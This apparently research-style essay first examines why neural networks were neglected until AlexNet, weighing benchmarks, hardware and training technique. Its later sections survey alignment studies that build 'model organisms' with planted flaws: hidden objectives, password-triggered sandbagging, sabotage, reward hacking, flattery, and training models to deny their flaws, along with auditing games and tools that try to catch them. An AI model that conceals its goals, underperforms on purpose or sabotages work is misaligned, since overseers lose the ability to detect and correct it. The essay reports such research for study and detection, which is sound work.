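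Krizhevsky presented the result in October 2012 at a vision conference in Florence. According to Understanding AI, LeCun called it an "unequivocal turning point" for computer vision after the talk. Li, who attended, recalled that most of her colleagues had regarded the neural network as a "dusty artifact". Malik, who was also there, remembers that everyone was impressed, but that people wondered whether other groups could reproduce the result and whether it would carry over to tasks such as finding several objects in one picture. Some also worried that training might get stuck at a poor solution.

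Sceptics and supporters went back to their laboratories to find out, and Malik says the evidence was quite clear within a year or two. One group adapted AlexNet to find objects in PASCAL VOC images and got the best results on that older benchmark. In the 2013 ImageNet contest, the vast majority of entries used convolutional networks, and nine teams beat AlexNet's 16.4% error rate. Oxford's error fell from 27.0% to 15.2%, and the University of Amsterdam's from 29.6% to 14.3%. These repetitions probably mattered as much as the original score, because Krizhevsky's unusual skill could have explained one team's success but not the success of nine.

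### What a deciding test needs

The case suggests some conditions that a test must meet if it is to settle a dispute between research directions:

1. The doubters accept the task before they know who will win.
2. There is enough training data for each serious method to show what it can do.
3. The correct answers are reliable, and the entrants can't see them.
4. Supporters of each method enter it themselves, under the same rules.
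5. The best existing methods still make many mistakes, so that a better one can win by a clear margin.
6. Other groups can repeat the result and try the method on other tasks.

One success can't show that all of these are necessary. Secret labels may have mattered more for trust than for accuracy. When the organisers of PASCAL VOC released the test labels in 2005, they found that some teams tried many settings on the test set and reported only the best result. But Schmidt describes a 2019 experiment in which he and his colleagues collected new test images for ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as they could. All the models did worse on the new images, the best of them by 11 points. The models that did best on the old test still did best on the new one, so years of reusing the same test images had not made the ranking misleading.

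The condition about training data can conflict with the one about equal rules, because a ban on outside data makes a comparison cleaner but excludes any method whose main strength is using such data. Some researchers wanted to train networks on large numbers of unlabelled pictures from outside the contest, and asked whether the rules allowed this. Russakovsky and colleagues list the restriction among the main criticisms they received, and in 2014 they opened a separate track for teams that used outside data.

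A test can also become too easy. Two people practised on ImageNet's categories and then took the test. The better one, who had studied 500 images, had a top-5 error of 5.1%, and the other had 12.0%. Conventional methods in 2012 had an error of 26%, so there was still a lot of room to improve before reaching scores like these. By 2021, a workshop description on NeurIPS's *ImageNet* page said that models were close to "solving" the benchmark. It could then no longer separate good methods as widely as it had in 2012.

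The hardest condition to meet was probably having the right methods in the contest. No one entered a deep network in 2010 or 2011, so anyone judging by those contests would have concluded that hand-designed features and SVMs were the best way to classify a million photographs.

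## Tests, hardware or technique: what held neural networks back

ImageNet came out in 2009. If it had come out ten or fifteen years earlier, it could have ended the neglect of neural networks only if someone had been able to train a network on it. Training AlexNet on ImageNet took five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards, which Nvidia sold for video games.

### AlexNet on earlier computers

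Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, timed neural network training on an older graphics card, the GTX 280, and on the same computer's dual-core processor. The card was 13 times faster on their smallest network and 73 times faster on their largest, which had 45 million weights. The card processed a million training examples for the largest network in 29 minutes, while the processor took more than a day.

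Their training procedure needs about ten arithmetic operations per weight for each example, so the card performed about 260 billion operations per second. The processor reached at most 14 billion, on a smaller network. If each of AlexNet's newer cards ran at about 500 billion, the whole training run took

2 cards × 5.5 days × 86,400 seconds × 500 billion ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ operations.

Estimating the amount of computation from the network's design gives nearly the same answer. Processing one image takes about 0.7 billion multiplications and as many additions. Training on that image takes roughly three times as many operations, and the program went through 1.2 million images about 90 times.

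In *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012) put a fast processor of 2011 at more than 60,000 times the speed of one from 1991, which is growth of about 73% a year. The first two rows of the table apply this rate backwards from the 2009 processor to give a rough estimate for earlier computers.

| Computer | Operations per second | Time to train AlexNet |
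|---|---|---|
| Processor, 1995 | 6 million | 2,500 years |
| Processor, 2005 | 1.6 billion | 10 years |
| Dual-core processor, 2009 | 14 billion | 1 year |
| One graphics card, 2009 | 260 billion | 3 weeks |
| Two graphics cards, 2012 | 1,000 billion | 5 to 6 days |

These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. A good workstation in 1995 may have been ten times faster than the table assumes, but the run would still have taken 250 years. A run that began on a typical processor in 2005 would have finished after AlexNet had won. The 2009 card also had too little memory to hold the network.

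### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better. Her main example is the delay in recognising deep networks. An ordinary processor works through instructions in sequence and fetches its data through a single channel. Training a network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which a graphics card can split into many small calculations and run simultaneously.

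Engineers built special computers for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s, but these had too few buyers to pay for developing new chips. Video games, by contrast, created a mass market for graphics cards. Hooker compares two experiments on the same image task. Google used 16,000 processor cores in 2012, and a year later another group needed only two cores and four graphics cards.

Software mattered too. Until the mid-1990s, AI researchers favoured the programming languages LISP and Prolog, which suit logical rules but are awkward for neural networks. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets*, a 2010 paper discussed below, adds that until 2007 a programmer who wanted to use a graphics card for anything other than graphics had to rewrite the calculation as a series of drawing operations.

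Graphics cards don't give networks an advantage over kernel methods, though. In *How to Scale Up Kernel Methods*, Lu, May and colleagues (2014) trained both on the same type of card. One pass over the data took 15 minutes for a kernel method with 25 million weights and 28 minutes for a network with 15 million. Cheap parallel computing helped any method that could use more computation to improve its accuracy. The computer vision methods that fell behind relied on hand-designed features, which don't improve with faster computers.

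Hooker admits it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies her argument to current chips, which suit transformers and may hold back alternatives such as text diffusion models.

Slow computers also help explain why the datasets were small. *Building high level features*, Google's paper on the 16,000-core experiment, says that researchers usually shrank their datasets and models to finish training in a practical amount of time, and gives images of 32 by 32 pixels as typical. If researchers chose small datasets because their computers could not handle larger ones, small tests and slow hardware are not fully separate explanations.

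### Digits, traffic signs and Chinese characters

Neural networks showed their strength on MNIST, a small benchmark, two years before AlexNet, which counts against the idea that small benchmarks had hidden it. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) trained ordinary networks without convolution, using plain backpropagation from random starting weights. Their best network had five hidden layers and 12 million weights, and misread 0.35% of the digits. An ordinary network with two hidden layers had misread 2.95% in the 1999 table.

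The test images and the 60,000 original training images were the same. One change was a graphics card, which ran the network about 40 times faster than the processor did. The other was that the program distorted all the training digits afresh before every pass, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. Training took 114.5 hours and would have taken about half a year on the processor alone.

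A smaller network from the same study had an error of 0.49%, below the 0.6% of the best SVM in Simard and colleagues' comparison. It trained in 23 hours on the graphics card, or about 39 days on the processor. By the late 2000s a patient researcher could therefore have beaten that SVM using only a processor. Cireşan and colleagues wrote that nobody had published such an experiment because deep networks had at first seemed no better than shallow ones, and because training large ones took weeks or months.

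The group went on to lower the error to 0.31% with a committee of networks, in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011), and to 0.23% in 2012 with 35 convolutional networks. It also won a 2011 contest to identify German traffic signs in photographs. GTSRB's *Results*, the contest's official table, lists these scores from the final session:

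| Entry | Signs identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Cireşan's group, committee of convolutional networks | 99.46% |
| Human volunteers, average | 98.84% |
| Another convolutional network | 98.31% |
| Random forest | 96.14% |
| Linear classifier on hand-designed features | 95.68% |

A deep network had already beaten hand-designed features on another large labelled dataset before AlexNet did so on ImageNet. In February 2012, eight months before Krizhevsky presented AlexNet, Cireşan and colleagues reported an error of 6.5% on handwritten Chinese characters, against 10.0% for the best earlier method. The dataset had 3,755 classes and about 939,000 training images. Their network learned from pixels, while all the earlier methods began by extracting features that people had designed. Training would have taken more than a year without graphics cards.

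These results did not persuade most vision researchers to adopt neural networks, possibly because characters and traffic signs are flat shapes designed to be easy to tell apart, so success on them might not carry over to photographs of dogs and teapots. This supports a version of the small-benchmark explanation in which the problem was the benchmarks' lack of relevance to ordinary photographs rather than their size.

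### Speech recognition changed first

Speech researchers began to adopt deep networks in 2009, and the first evidence for them came from TIMIT, a dataset with five hours of recordings. The standard method combined a hidden Markov model with Gaussian mixtures, which are sums of bell curves that measure how well a short slice of sound fits each state of the model. The new systems kept the Markov model and replaced the mixtures with a deep network.

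*New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition* (Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury, 2013) reports that the first network was only slightly better than the best rival system on TIMIT, a small benchmark. But researchers at Microsoft compared the two systems' mistakes and found them very different. This suggested that the network had strengths the older system lacked, and encouraged the researchers to continue.

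Hinton started a summer project at Microsoft the same year. Within months, he and two students matched a system the company had worked on for more than a decade, according to a passage by Metz that Haigh quotes in Communications of the ACM. Another of Hinton's students took the approach to Google, which soon used it on Android phones.

*Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) collected results from four research groups. The table lists the five larger tasks in order of how much speech the network trained on. Each error is a wrong word, except in the first row, where it is a sentence with any mistake.

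| Task | Hours of training speech | Older system, error | With deep network, error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing voice search | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% | 16% |
| Broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% | 7% |
| Switchboard (telephone calls) | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% | 32% |
| YouTube | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% | 9% |
| Google Voice Input | 5,870 | about 16% | 12.3% | 23% |

In the table, the networks' advantage did not grow steadily with the amount of data. The table can't rule out such a trend, because the tasks also differ in difficulty and in how well people had tuned the older systems. But 24 hours of data was enough for a clear gain.

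On Switchboard, the network trained on 309 hours of speech and an older system trained on 2,000 hours had the same error, 18.6%. A large collection of speech therefore already existed, and the older method could also make good use of it. The network's depth made a large difference. With the same 309 hours and nearly the same number of weights, error fell from 25.7% with one hidden layer to 19.6% with seven.

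Hinton and colleagues explain the earlier failure similarly. They write that around 1990, neither the hardware nor the learning algorithms were good enough to train deep networks on large amounts of data, and shallow networks did not outperform Gaussian mixtures by enough to replace them. One pass of the seven-layer network over the Switchboard recordings requires roughly 3 × 10¹⁶ operations, which would take about seven months on the 2005 processor in the earlier table.

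### What technique contributed

Better techniques could in principle have come much earlier, because some of them need no special hardware. The size of the starting weights is a good example. Suppose that each unit in a network adds up n inputs, and that the starting weights are random numbers with a typical size of s. Ignoring the bend in each unit's function, passing through a layer multiplies the size of the signal by about

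s × √n

With 1,000 inputs per layer and weights of about 0.01, each layer multiplies the size of the signal by 0.32, so after eight layers the signal has shrunk to a ten-thousandth of its original size. With weights of about 0.1, it grows ten-thousandfold. Gradients shrink or grow in the same way during backpropagation, so training fails with either choice. The best size for the weights is 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs, or about 0.03 here. The starting weights that Cireşan and colleagues used in 2010 had a typical size of 0.029, which is about right for layers of 1,000 units.

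Pre-training, which revived interest in deep networks in 2006, is a way to find good starting weights. It trains one layer at a time, without labels, to model the patterns in that layer's input, and then runs backpropagation on the whole network. On TIMIT it reduced the error of a six-layer network from 23.4% to 22.4%, and on Switchboard it reduced the error by less than a point. Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury concluded that with plenty of labelled data its main effect was to get the weights to about the right scale, which simpler methods can also do.

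By 2013, speech researchers had also learned that networks train much faster with rectified units, and that although these units overfit sooner, dropout prevents this effectively. Networks also do better when they are given less processed sound and predict finer categories of sound that depend on the neighbouring sounds. These techniques improved the results, but rectified units and dropout can't have been necessary for the recovery of neural networks, because the 2010 record on MNIST and the first successes in speech used neither.

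Progress in technique also depended on hardware. According to Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury, training was so slow at first, even on graphics cards, that nobody could run enough experiments to find out which parts of the successful method mattered. The formula for starting weights is simple enough that somebody could have worked it out on paper in 1990, but it would have been hard to show on the computers of the time that deep networks were worth the effort.

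### Kernel methods on the same data

More data did not always put neural networks ahead of kernel methods. Lu and colleagues compared deep networks that had no convolutional layers with kernel methods that used up to 4 million random features per example. Random features approximate the kernel, which avoids the need for a huge kernel matrix.

| Task | Kernel method, error | Deep network without convolution, error |
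|---|---|---|
| MNIST, with 6.75 million distorted digits | 0.85% | 0.69% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 42.2% | 43.3% |
| Bengali speech | 70.0% | 69.5% |
| Cantonese speech | 65.7% | 66.3% |

Each speech task had about 7.5 million training examples, six times as many as ImageNet, taken as short slices from 20 hours of recordings. The kernel method and the neural networks performed almost equally well. The kernel method was much easier to tune, with only two or three settings to choose, whereas researchers often pick the best network from hundreds or thousands of candidates.

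The comparison leaves out convolutional networks. The ordinary network and the kernel method both got more than 40% of the photographs in CIFAR-10 wrong, while the convolutional networks of Cireşan and colleagues had got 11.2% wrong two years earlier. The assumptions built into convolution mattered far more on photographs than the choice between an ordinary network and a kernel.

May, Bagheri Garakani and colleagues (2017) extended the comparison to four speech datasets in *Kernel Approximation Methods for Speech Recognition*. They again found kernels comparable to networks, but only after adding three techniques. One of these, a limited form of feature learning, repeatedly draws new random features and keeps the most useful ones. Without such techniques, kernels that seemed as good as networks at classifying single slices of sound often transcribed speech less accurately.

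By then kernel methods had fallen behind neural networks on large problems. Lu and colleagues called it a "common misconception" that kernel methods could not catch up, and blamed the lack of large-scale successes mainly on the amount of computation required, a complaint that supporters of neural networks could have made in 1997.

### The attraction of theory

SVMs would have been attractive even with slightly worse scores, because their training problem has a single best solution. The problem is convex, meaning that the error surface is shaped like one bowl. In the 1990s nobody could guarantee that training a neural network would end in a good solution.

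SVMs also came with guarantees about new data. One of Vapnik's results applies when a margin separates the two classes completely:

expected error ≤ (expected number of support vectors) / n

Here n is the number of training examples, the support vectors are the examples with non-zero weights, and the error is, strictly, that of an SVM trained on n − 1 examples. The bound holds because removing an example with zero weight and retraining does not move the boundary, so the SVM still classifies that example correctly. Only support vectors can become mistakes when left out. If an SVM has 50 support vectors on average among 1,000 examples, its expected error is at most 5%. No comparably simple and useful result existed for networks.

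This attraction outlasted the SVM's popularity. In 2017 May and colleagues still named theoretical guarantees and tractable training as reasons to use kernels. But theory can't explain why the neglect of networks ended when it did, because nobody had supplied the missing theory by 2012. Almost five years after AlexNet, Malik wrote in Communications of the ACM that there was still no convincing proof that network training was reliable, only compelling experimental evidence. Theory probably decided which method many researchers chose while scores were close, but counted for much less once networks led by ten points.

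### Training data and test data in ImageNet

ImageNet's training images let a network learn good features, and its test images showed that the network had learned them. A much smaller test set would have been enough to show this, even though people who favor the small-benchmark explanation usually credit the test set. With error rates of 16.4% and 26.2%, the standard error of the difference is about √(0.33/N) for N test images. The gap of 9.8 points is three standard errors wide when N is about 310, which is roughly twice the size of the Iris dataset and far fewer than the 100,000 test images the contest used.

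ImageNet's 1.2 million training images were much harder to replace. The version of AlexNet that got the best results on PASCAL VOC was first trained on ImageNet. PASCAL VOC could show the networks' advantage, but its own training set was too small to train them that well. Similarly, MNIST's test images had not changed since the 1990s, and the networks of 2010 needed only more computation and an endless supply of distorted training digits to do better on them.

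Preventing the neglect of neural networks in the 1990s would therefore have required training data and computers as well as a better test.

### ImageNet in 1995 without graphics cards

Nobody could have built ImageNet in 1995, because it depended on photographs that people had put on the web and on workers who labelled them through a website. Even if it had existed, a month on the 1995 processor in the table would have allowed about 1.6 × 10¹³ operations, 1/30,000 of what AlexNet's training used. That is enough to train a network with about 1/300 of AlexNet's computation per image, for one pass over the images instead of 90.

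Such a network would probably have done badly. An SVM with a Gaussian kernel would have struggled too, because its kernel matrix would have been huge. A simple classifier using hand-designed features would probably have won. ImageNet would then have been strong evidence for the wrong long-term conclusion, and supporters of neural networks could no longer have blamed small datasets for the networks' poor results.

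A rich laboratory might have done better with a parallel supercomputer, but even one a thousand times faster than the processor in the table would have needed two and a half years for a single run. A famous unsolved benchmark could also have attracted money for special chips. That might have brought the recovery forward by a few years, though the special chips engineers built then failed commercially.

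### Graphics cards in 2012 without ImageNet

With graphics cards but no ImageNet, speech recognition would still have changed as it did, because that change began in 2009 and did not depend on photographs. Neural networks would also have held the records for handwriting, traffic signs and CIFAR-10, since they already held them by February 2012.

Neural networks would have taken longer to succeed at recognizing ordinary photographs. Vision researchers would have had PASCAL VOC and Caltech-101, which were too small to train a large network from random weights. But large technology companies had plenty of images, money for labels and, after the results in speech, a reason to try networks on other problems. A delay of one to three years seems plausible, and hand-designed features would very likely have lost their lead before 2020.

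### When the neglect became a mistake

Neural networks were held back from about 1996 to 2012. Slow computers plausibly explain most of this period, up to some point between 2007, when graphics cards became easy to program, and 2009. Until then, nobody could have trained networks as large as those that later outperformed other methods at recognizing speech and images, whatever tests the field used. Poor technique is another possible explanation for many of the same years. If researchers had known in 1996 how to set the starting weights, networks might have recovered a few years sooner, but not ten.

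The lack of a large set of labelled photographs then became the main obstacle in computer vision, until ImageNet came out in 2009. Tests that were too small or too unlike real photographs caused perhaps two or three years of delay in vision, and almost none in speech recognition. The delay caused by theory and fashion is harder to estimate. They reduced the number of people working on networks, and are probably part of the reason nobody entered a deep network in the ImageNet contests of 2010 and 2011, when the data and the graphics cards were both available.

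Anyone who only wanted the most accurate method should have considered neural networks from around 2010 in speech and handwriting recognition, and from 2011 or early 2012 in computer vision. Before that, an SVM or a good set of hand-designed features was usually a reasonable choice.

Cireşan and colleagues estimate that computing power per euro had grown by a factor of 100 to 1,000 every decade. A funder in 1996 could have expected this growth to continue, but had little evidence that neural networks would gain more from it than other methods. By 2007 Bengio and LeCun had published results in which a neural network beat an SVM by a wide margin on cluttered photographs of toys. A funder who took that result seriously would have had reason to support neural networks five years before AlexNet.

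## Models with planted flaws as tests of alignment methods

Alignment researchers in 2023 had very few test results to look at, whereas a funder considering neural networks in 2007 at least had some. Hubinger and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a proposal from the AI company Anthropic, that the field was choosing its research directions mostly based on philosophical arguments. For example, researchers expected interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to help expose deceptive models, but they had no model known to be deceptive to try it on.

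Hubinger and colleagues worried most about a model that behaves well in training so that its developers will deploy it, and then pursues a different goal. They gave two reasons why nobody had seen a clear case. Models at the time may have lacked some of the necessary abilities, such as knowing whether they were in training, and a model that deceives well would pass the tests meant to catch it. Less dramatic flaws are also hard to study. According to *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), researchers often don't know the ground truth for misalignment that arises naturally, and can't easily control the other factors involved. Planting the flaw deliberately reduces both problems.

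Hubinger and colleagues described four degrees of realism. In the least realistic case, a model shows a flaw because researchers trained it to. In the next, the flaw arises in a set-up that makes it especially likely. In the third, it arises in normal training, and in the most realistic case, it arises despite training designed to prevent it. They planned to start with a lot of "spoonfeeding" and gradually withdraw it. In the LessWrong comments on *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, one reader objected that experiments with any spoonfeeding "aren't very informative" about what a model would do by itself. That is a reasonable objection to using model organisms to predict how often failures will occur. Comparing detection methods doesn't require the flaw to arise by itself, but the flaw does have to be present in the model in roughly the same way as a natural one.

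### How researchers build an organism

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built a benchmark of 56 models with hidden flaws. Their procedure shows the usual steps:

1. They chose 14 flaws. One model flatters every user, another invents citations about AI safety, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.
2. They trained each flaw into copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Some copies learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the flaw, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents about a model with the flaw.
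3. They ran each model through 50 scenarios designed to bring out the flaw, and checked that it showed the flaw more often than the original Llama did.
4. They trained the models not to admit the flaw when asked. They did this in two ways, one of which worked better. With 14 flaws, two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them, this gives 56 models.
5. An AI agent that did not know the flaw investigated each model, using one auditing tool at a time.
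6. The agent made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them described the planted flaw.

The third step needs an extra check when a flaw should appear only in certain situations. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted a tendency to choose low drug doses for Asian patients. They measured how often the model did so when the question mentioned that the patient was Asian and when that detail was removed. A model that chose low doses for everyone would have a different flaw from the one they intended.

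### Games with human auditors

An early study, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), tested removal instead of detection. Hubinger and colleagues planted deceptive behaviours in language models and found that these persisted through safety training, according to a summary by Wang and colleagues. Under the 2023 proposal, if such training had removed every planted deception, this would have been evidence that deception of this kind is unlikely in practice. The study did not provide that evidence. *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), an AXRP podcast interview, already discussed whether these models are a proper stand-in for deception that develops during training.

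Sheshadri and colleagues describe a 2025 game in which Marks and colleagues challenged four teams to find a model's hidden objective. Marks and colleagues had given the model an objective related to reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training in ways the developers did not intend, and they trained the model to conceal it. Three of the teams found the objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that inspecting the model's internal features helped. But with four teams and one model, it is hard to separate a tool's value from its users' skill. The same teams also couldn't repeat the test, because they now knew the objective.

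Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, gave the same game to AI agents, which can play it as often as researchers like. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions, and tended to fixate on its early guesses. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Another agent builds a test for a flaw that a researcher names. Its tests distinguished models with the flaw from models without it in 88% of runs. Checking for a known flaw was evidently much easier than discovering an unknown one.

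Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, added harmless models to the game. Sandbagging means hiding one's ability in a test. A "red team", mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, trained two models to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. It also trained three harmless models with odd habits. A "blue team" then had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers, and classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, the same score it would have got by calling every model a sandbagger.

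Still, some methods did better than others in the game. Reading the models' answers and varying the prompts worked badly. Probes, simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception, correctly flagged one sandbagger on many tests, but the harmless models' odd habits also triggered them. Training each model on a single correct answer to a test question worked best, and restored the full ability of both sandbaggers. It sometimes raised the scores of harmless models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it.

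Two months later, a game at Anthropic with the same number of models had the opposite result. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work but not to hide this, and added two benign ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations. A human auditor then had two hours with the results and identified all five models correctly. The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because the clearest examples got lost among thousands of conversations. The auditor found the other two by reading the conversations with the highest scores for worrying behaviour.

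Random guessing would classify five models correctly once in 32 tries, so the perfect score is only moderate evidence. The conversations the auditor found are stronger evidence, since some included open statements of intent to sabotage Anthropic. Concealment probably explains most of the difference between the two games. But the auditors, flaws and underlying models also differed, and neither game can show how the other's methods would have done.

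### What AuditBench separated

Sheshadri and colleagues could compare tools more systematically because their investigator was an agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. They ran it 16 times on every model with every tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool. In every run, the agent could also hold ordinary conversations with the model it was investigating. For some of the tools, the table shows how often the agent found the flaw.

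| Tool given to the investigator | Flaw found |
|---|---|
| None, only ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text instead of answering a user. In user sampling, it writes what a user might say next, and in prefilling, the investigator supplies the first words of the model's answer. A helper model made these techniques useful by writing a wide range of prompts for them. Without the helper, the investigator hardly took advantage of them, and it never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Results in AuditBench therefore depended much more on how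 well the investigator used a technique than on which technique it used.

Whether interpretability tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the flawed models. On document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, five tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 points.

Results with other tools also depended on how the models were trained. With text completion and a helper, the investigator found the flaw in 86.6% of runs on one group of document-trained models and 82.6% on the other. Its overall average was 58.0%, which implies a success rate of only about 31% on models trained on conversations. Had Sheshadri and colleagues built only document-trained models, text completion would have seemed close to solving the problem. On the hardest group, which combined conversation training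 with the stronger training against confession, nine of the 12 tools did worse than ordinary conversation, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

Some tools made a big difference for particular flaws. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when users discussed specific laws. The investigator found this flaw in one run out of 16 using ordinary conversation. It found the flaw in eight runs with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity down into features that people can interpret, and in 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activity in words. These last two figures may be too high because Sheshadri and colleagues had developed their tools partly on this model. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. No interpretability tool helped with this flaw, but the investigator found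 it through user sampling with a helper in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

The scores also look more precise than they are, because each tool's 896 runs cover only 14 flaws, and a tool tends to do well or badly on all the runs for a given flaw. Treating the runs as independent gives a standard error of about 1.6 points, which is too small. With Petri's reports, the investigator found a tendency to agree with mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, against 17 without them. But it found a model's tendency to withhold information to protect animals in only 37 runs with the reports, against 60 without them. A different choice of flaws could easily reverse a gap of five points, though probably not one of 20.

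Each score depends on the investigator as well as the tool. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of programming problems, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Honesty steering, which alters a model's internal activity to make it more honest, often made models confess to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

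A stronger investigator might get more out of the same evidence. The low ranking of interpretability tools could therefore hold for Claude Haiku 4.5 but not for its successors, much as SVMs may have been the right choice for the computers of 1997. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help to use a tool well.

### Flaws that arise as a side effect

Flawed models can also be made indirectly, through emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. In 2025 Turner and colleagues released models of this kind, trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three such models on 168 questions outside their training topics, with eight answers to each. The medical model gave misaligned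 answers 26.8% of the time, the finance model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%.

The same paper compared how the three models rated 50 pairs of answers, one aligned and one misaligned. Training had moved the medical and finance models towards the misaligned answer in every pair, and the sports model in 49. This suggests that the three models have something in common, but the misaligned answers all came from the medical model, which weakens this evidence. If the models do share a mechanism, testing a method on all three is closer to running one test than three.

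The training data can even be harmless. For one of the organisms in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, the researchers used only conversations in which a user gave a correct answer and the model confirmed it. They then checked whether the model would also confirm wrong answers. They used this and three other organisms to test consistency training, a family of methods that make a model's answers agree with one another. As the title indicates, such training can strengthen an existing flaw, which would have been hard to learn from a model whose flaws the researchers didn't know.

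A 2025 Anthropic study of reward hacking, by MacDiarmid and colleagues, came closer to natural conditions. The researchers told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, in some cases through invented documents, and then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat and also became misaligned on tests unrelated to programming. It would sabotage work or cooperate with malicious users, although nobody had trained it to do so. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* lists three remedies that worked: preventing the cheating, making safety training more varied, and "inoculation prompting", which presents the cheating as acceptable during training.

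Other researchers have found this organism hard to reproduce. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the procedure at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. All four learned to cheat when their prompts described the cheats, but only two did when the information came from documents alone. The wider misalignment was inconsistent. The worst of the models trained with documents alone had an average misalignment rate of 12.8% over six tests, but it framed a colleague 65% of the time in one test and averaged about 2.4% on the other five. A second training run of the same model, with a different random seed, produced a version that framed the colleague 39% of the time.

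Two of the four models also became more misaligned from reading the documents, before any training on the programming tasks. Anthropic had not found this with its own model. Differences this large would make it hard to compare remedies. If the rate on the colleague test fell from 65% to 39% after a remedy was applied, a researcher would need many training runs to know whether the remedy had caused the drop. Flaws that arise as a side effect are more realistic than planted ones, but so far they are less dependable as a test.

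### Whether planted flaws are easier or harder to find

A biologist can check whether a result in mice holds in people. Golechha and colleagues point out that alignment researchers can't make the equivalent check, because the dangerous models they care about don't exist yet and nobody knows what they will look like. Researchers can therefore judge how realistic their model organisms are only from indirect evidence.

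Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found strong evidence that many planted flaws are too easy to find. They fed 10,000 unrelated web texts to a model before and after its special training, and recorded its internal activity at the start of each text. They then calculated the average change,

δ = average of (h_after − h_before)

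where h is the list of numbers that represents the activity in a middle layer. Translating δ into words often revealed what the training had been about. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the words included "culinary", although the web texts had nothing to do with baking.

An agent that saw this information correctly identified the general subject of the training for 30 of 33 organisms (91%). An agent that could only ask the models up to 50 questions did so for 39%. Minder and colleagues think the trace comes from overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by always leaning towards cakes. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. A detection method could therefore do very well on these organisms by picking up a side effect of how they were built, which may be absent in models with natural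 flaws.

Mixing unrelated text into the training data seemed to fix this problem. When half the data was unrelated text, the agents' average grade fell below the level that counted as identifying the subject. But some models also learned the false facts less well, so the flaw may have been harder to find partly because it was weaker.

Szablewski and colleagues controlled for this. They trained 61 small models with three harmless quirks: false beliefs about cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions. They planted each quirk through seven training routes and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Four interpretability methods still gave very different results for different routes, and the ranking of the routes changed from quirk to quirk. Mixing in unrelated data made the quirk harder for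 activation oracles to find in two of eight comparisons, easier in two, and about as hard in four. Shuffling the order of the training data for the cake quirk barely changed the results, so chance in training doesn't explain the differences.

Working the quirk into the model's original training instead of adding it afterwards tended to produce harder cases, as did having a different model learn the quirk from the first model's answers. Activation oracles identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in models that learned it from another model's answers, compared with 41.1% in models trained directly. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that answers written in a model's ordinary style leave fewer traces than unnatural training texts do.

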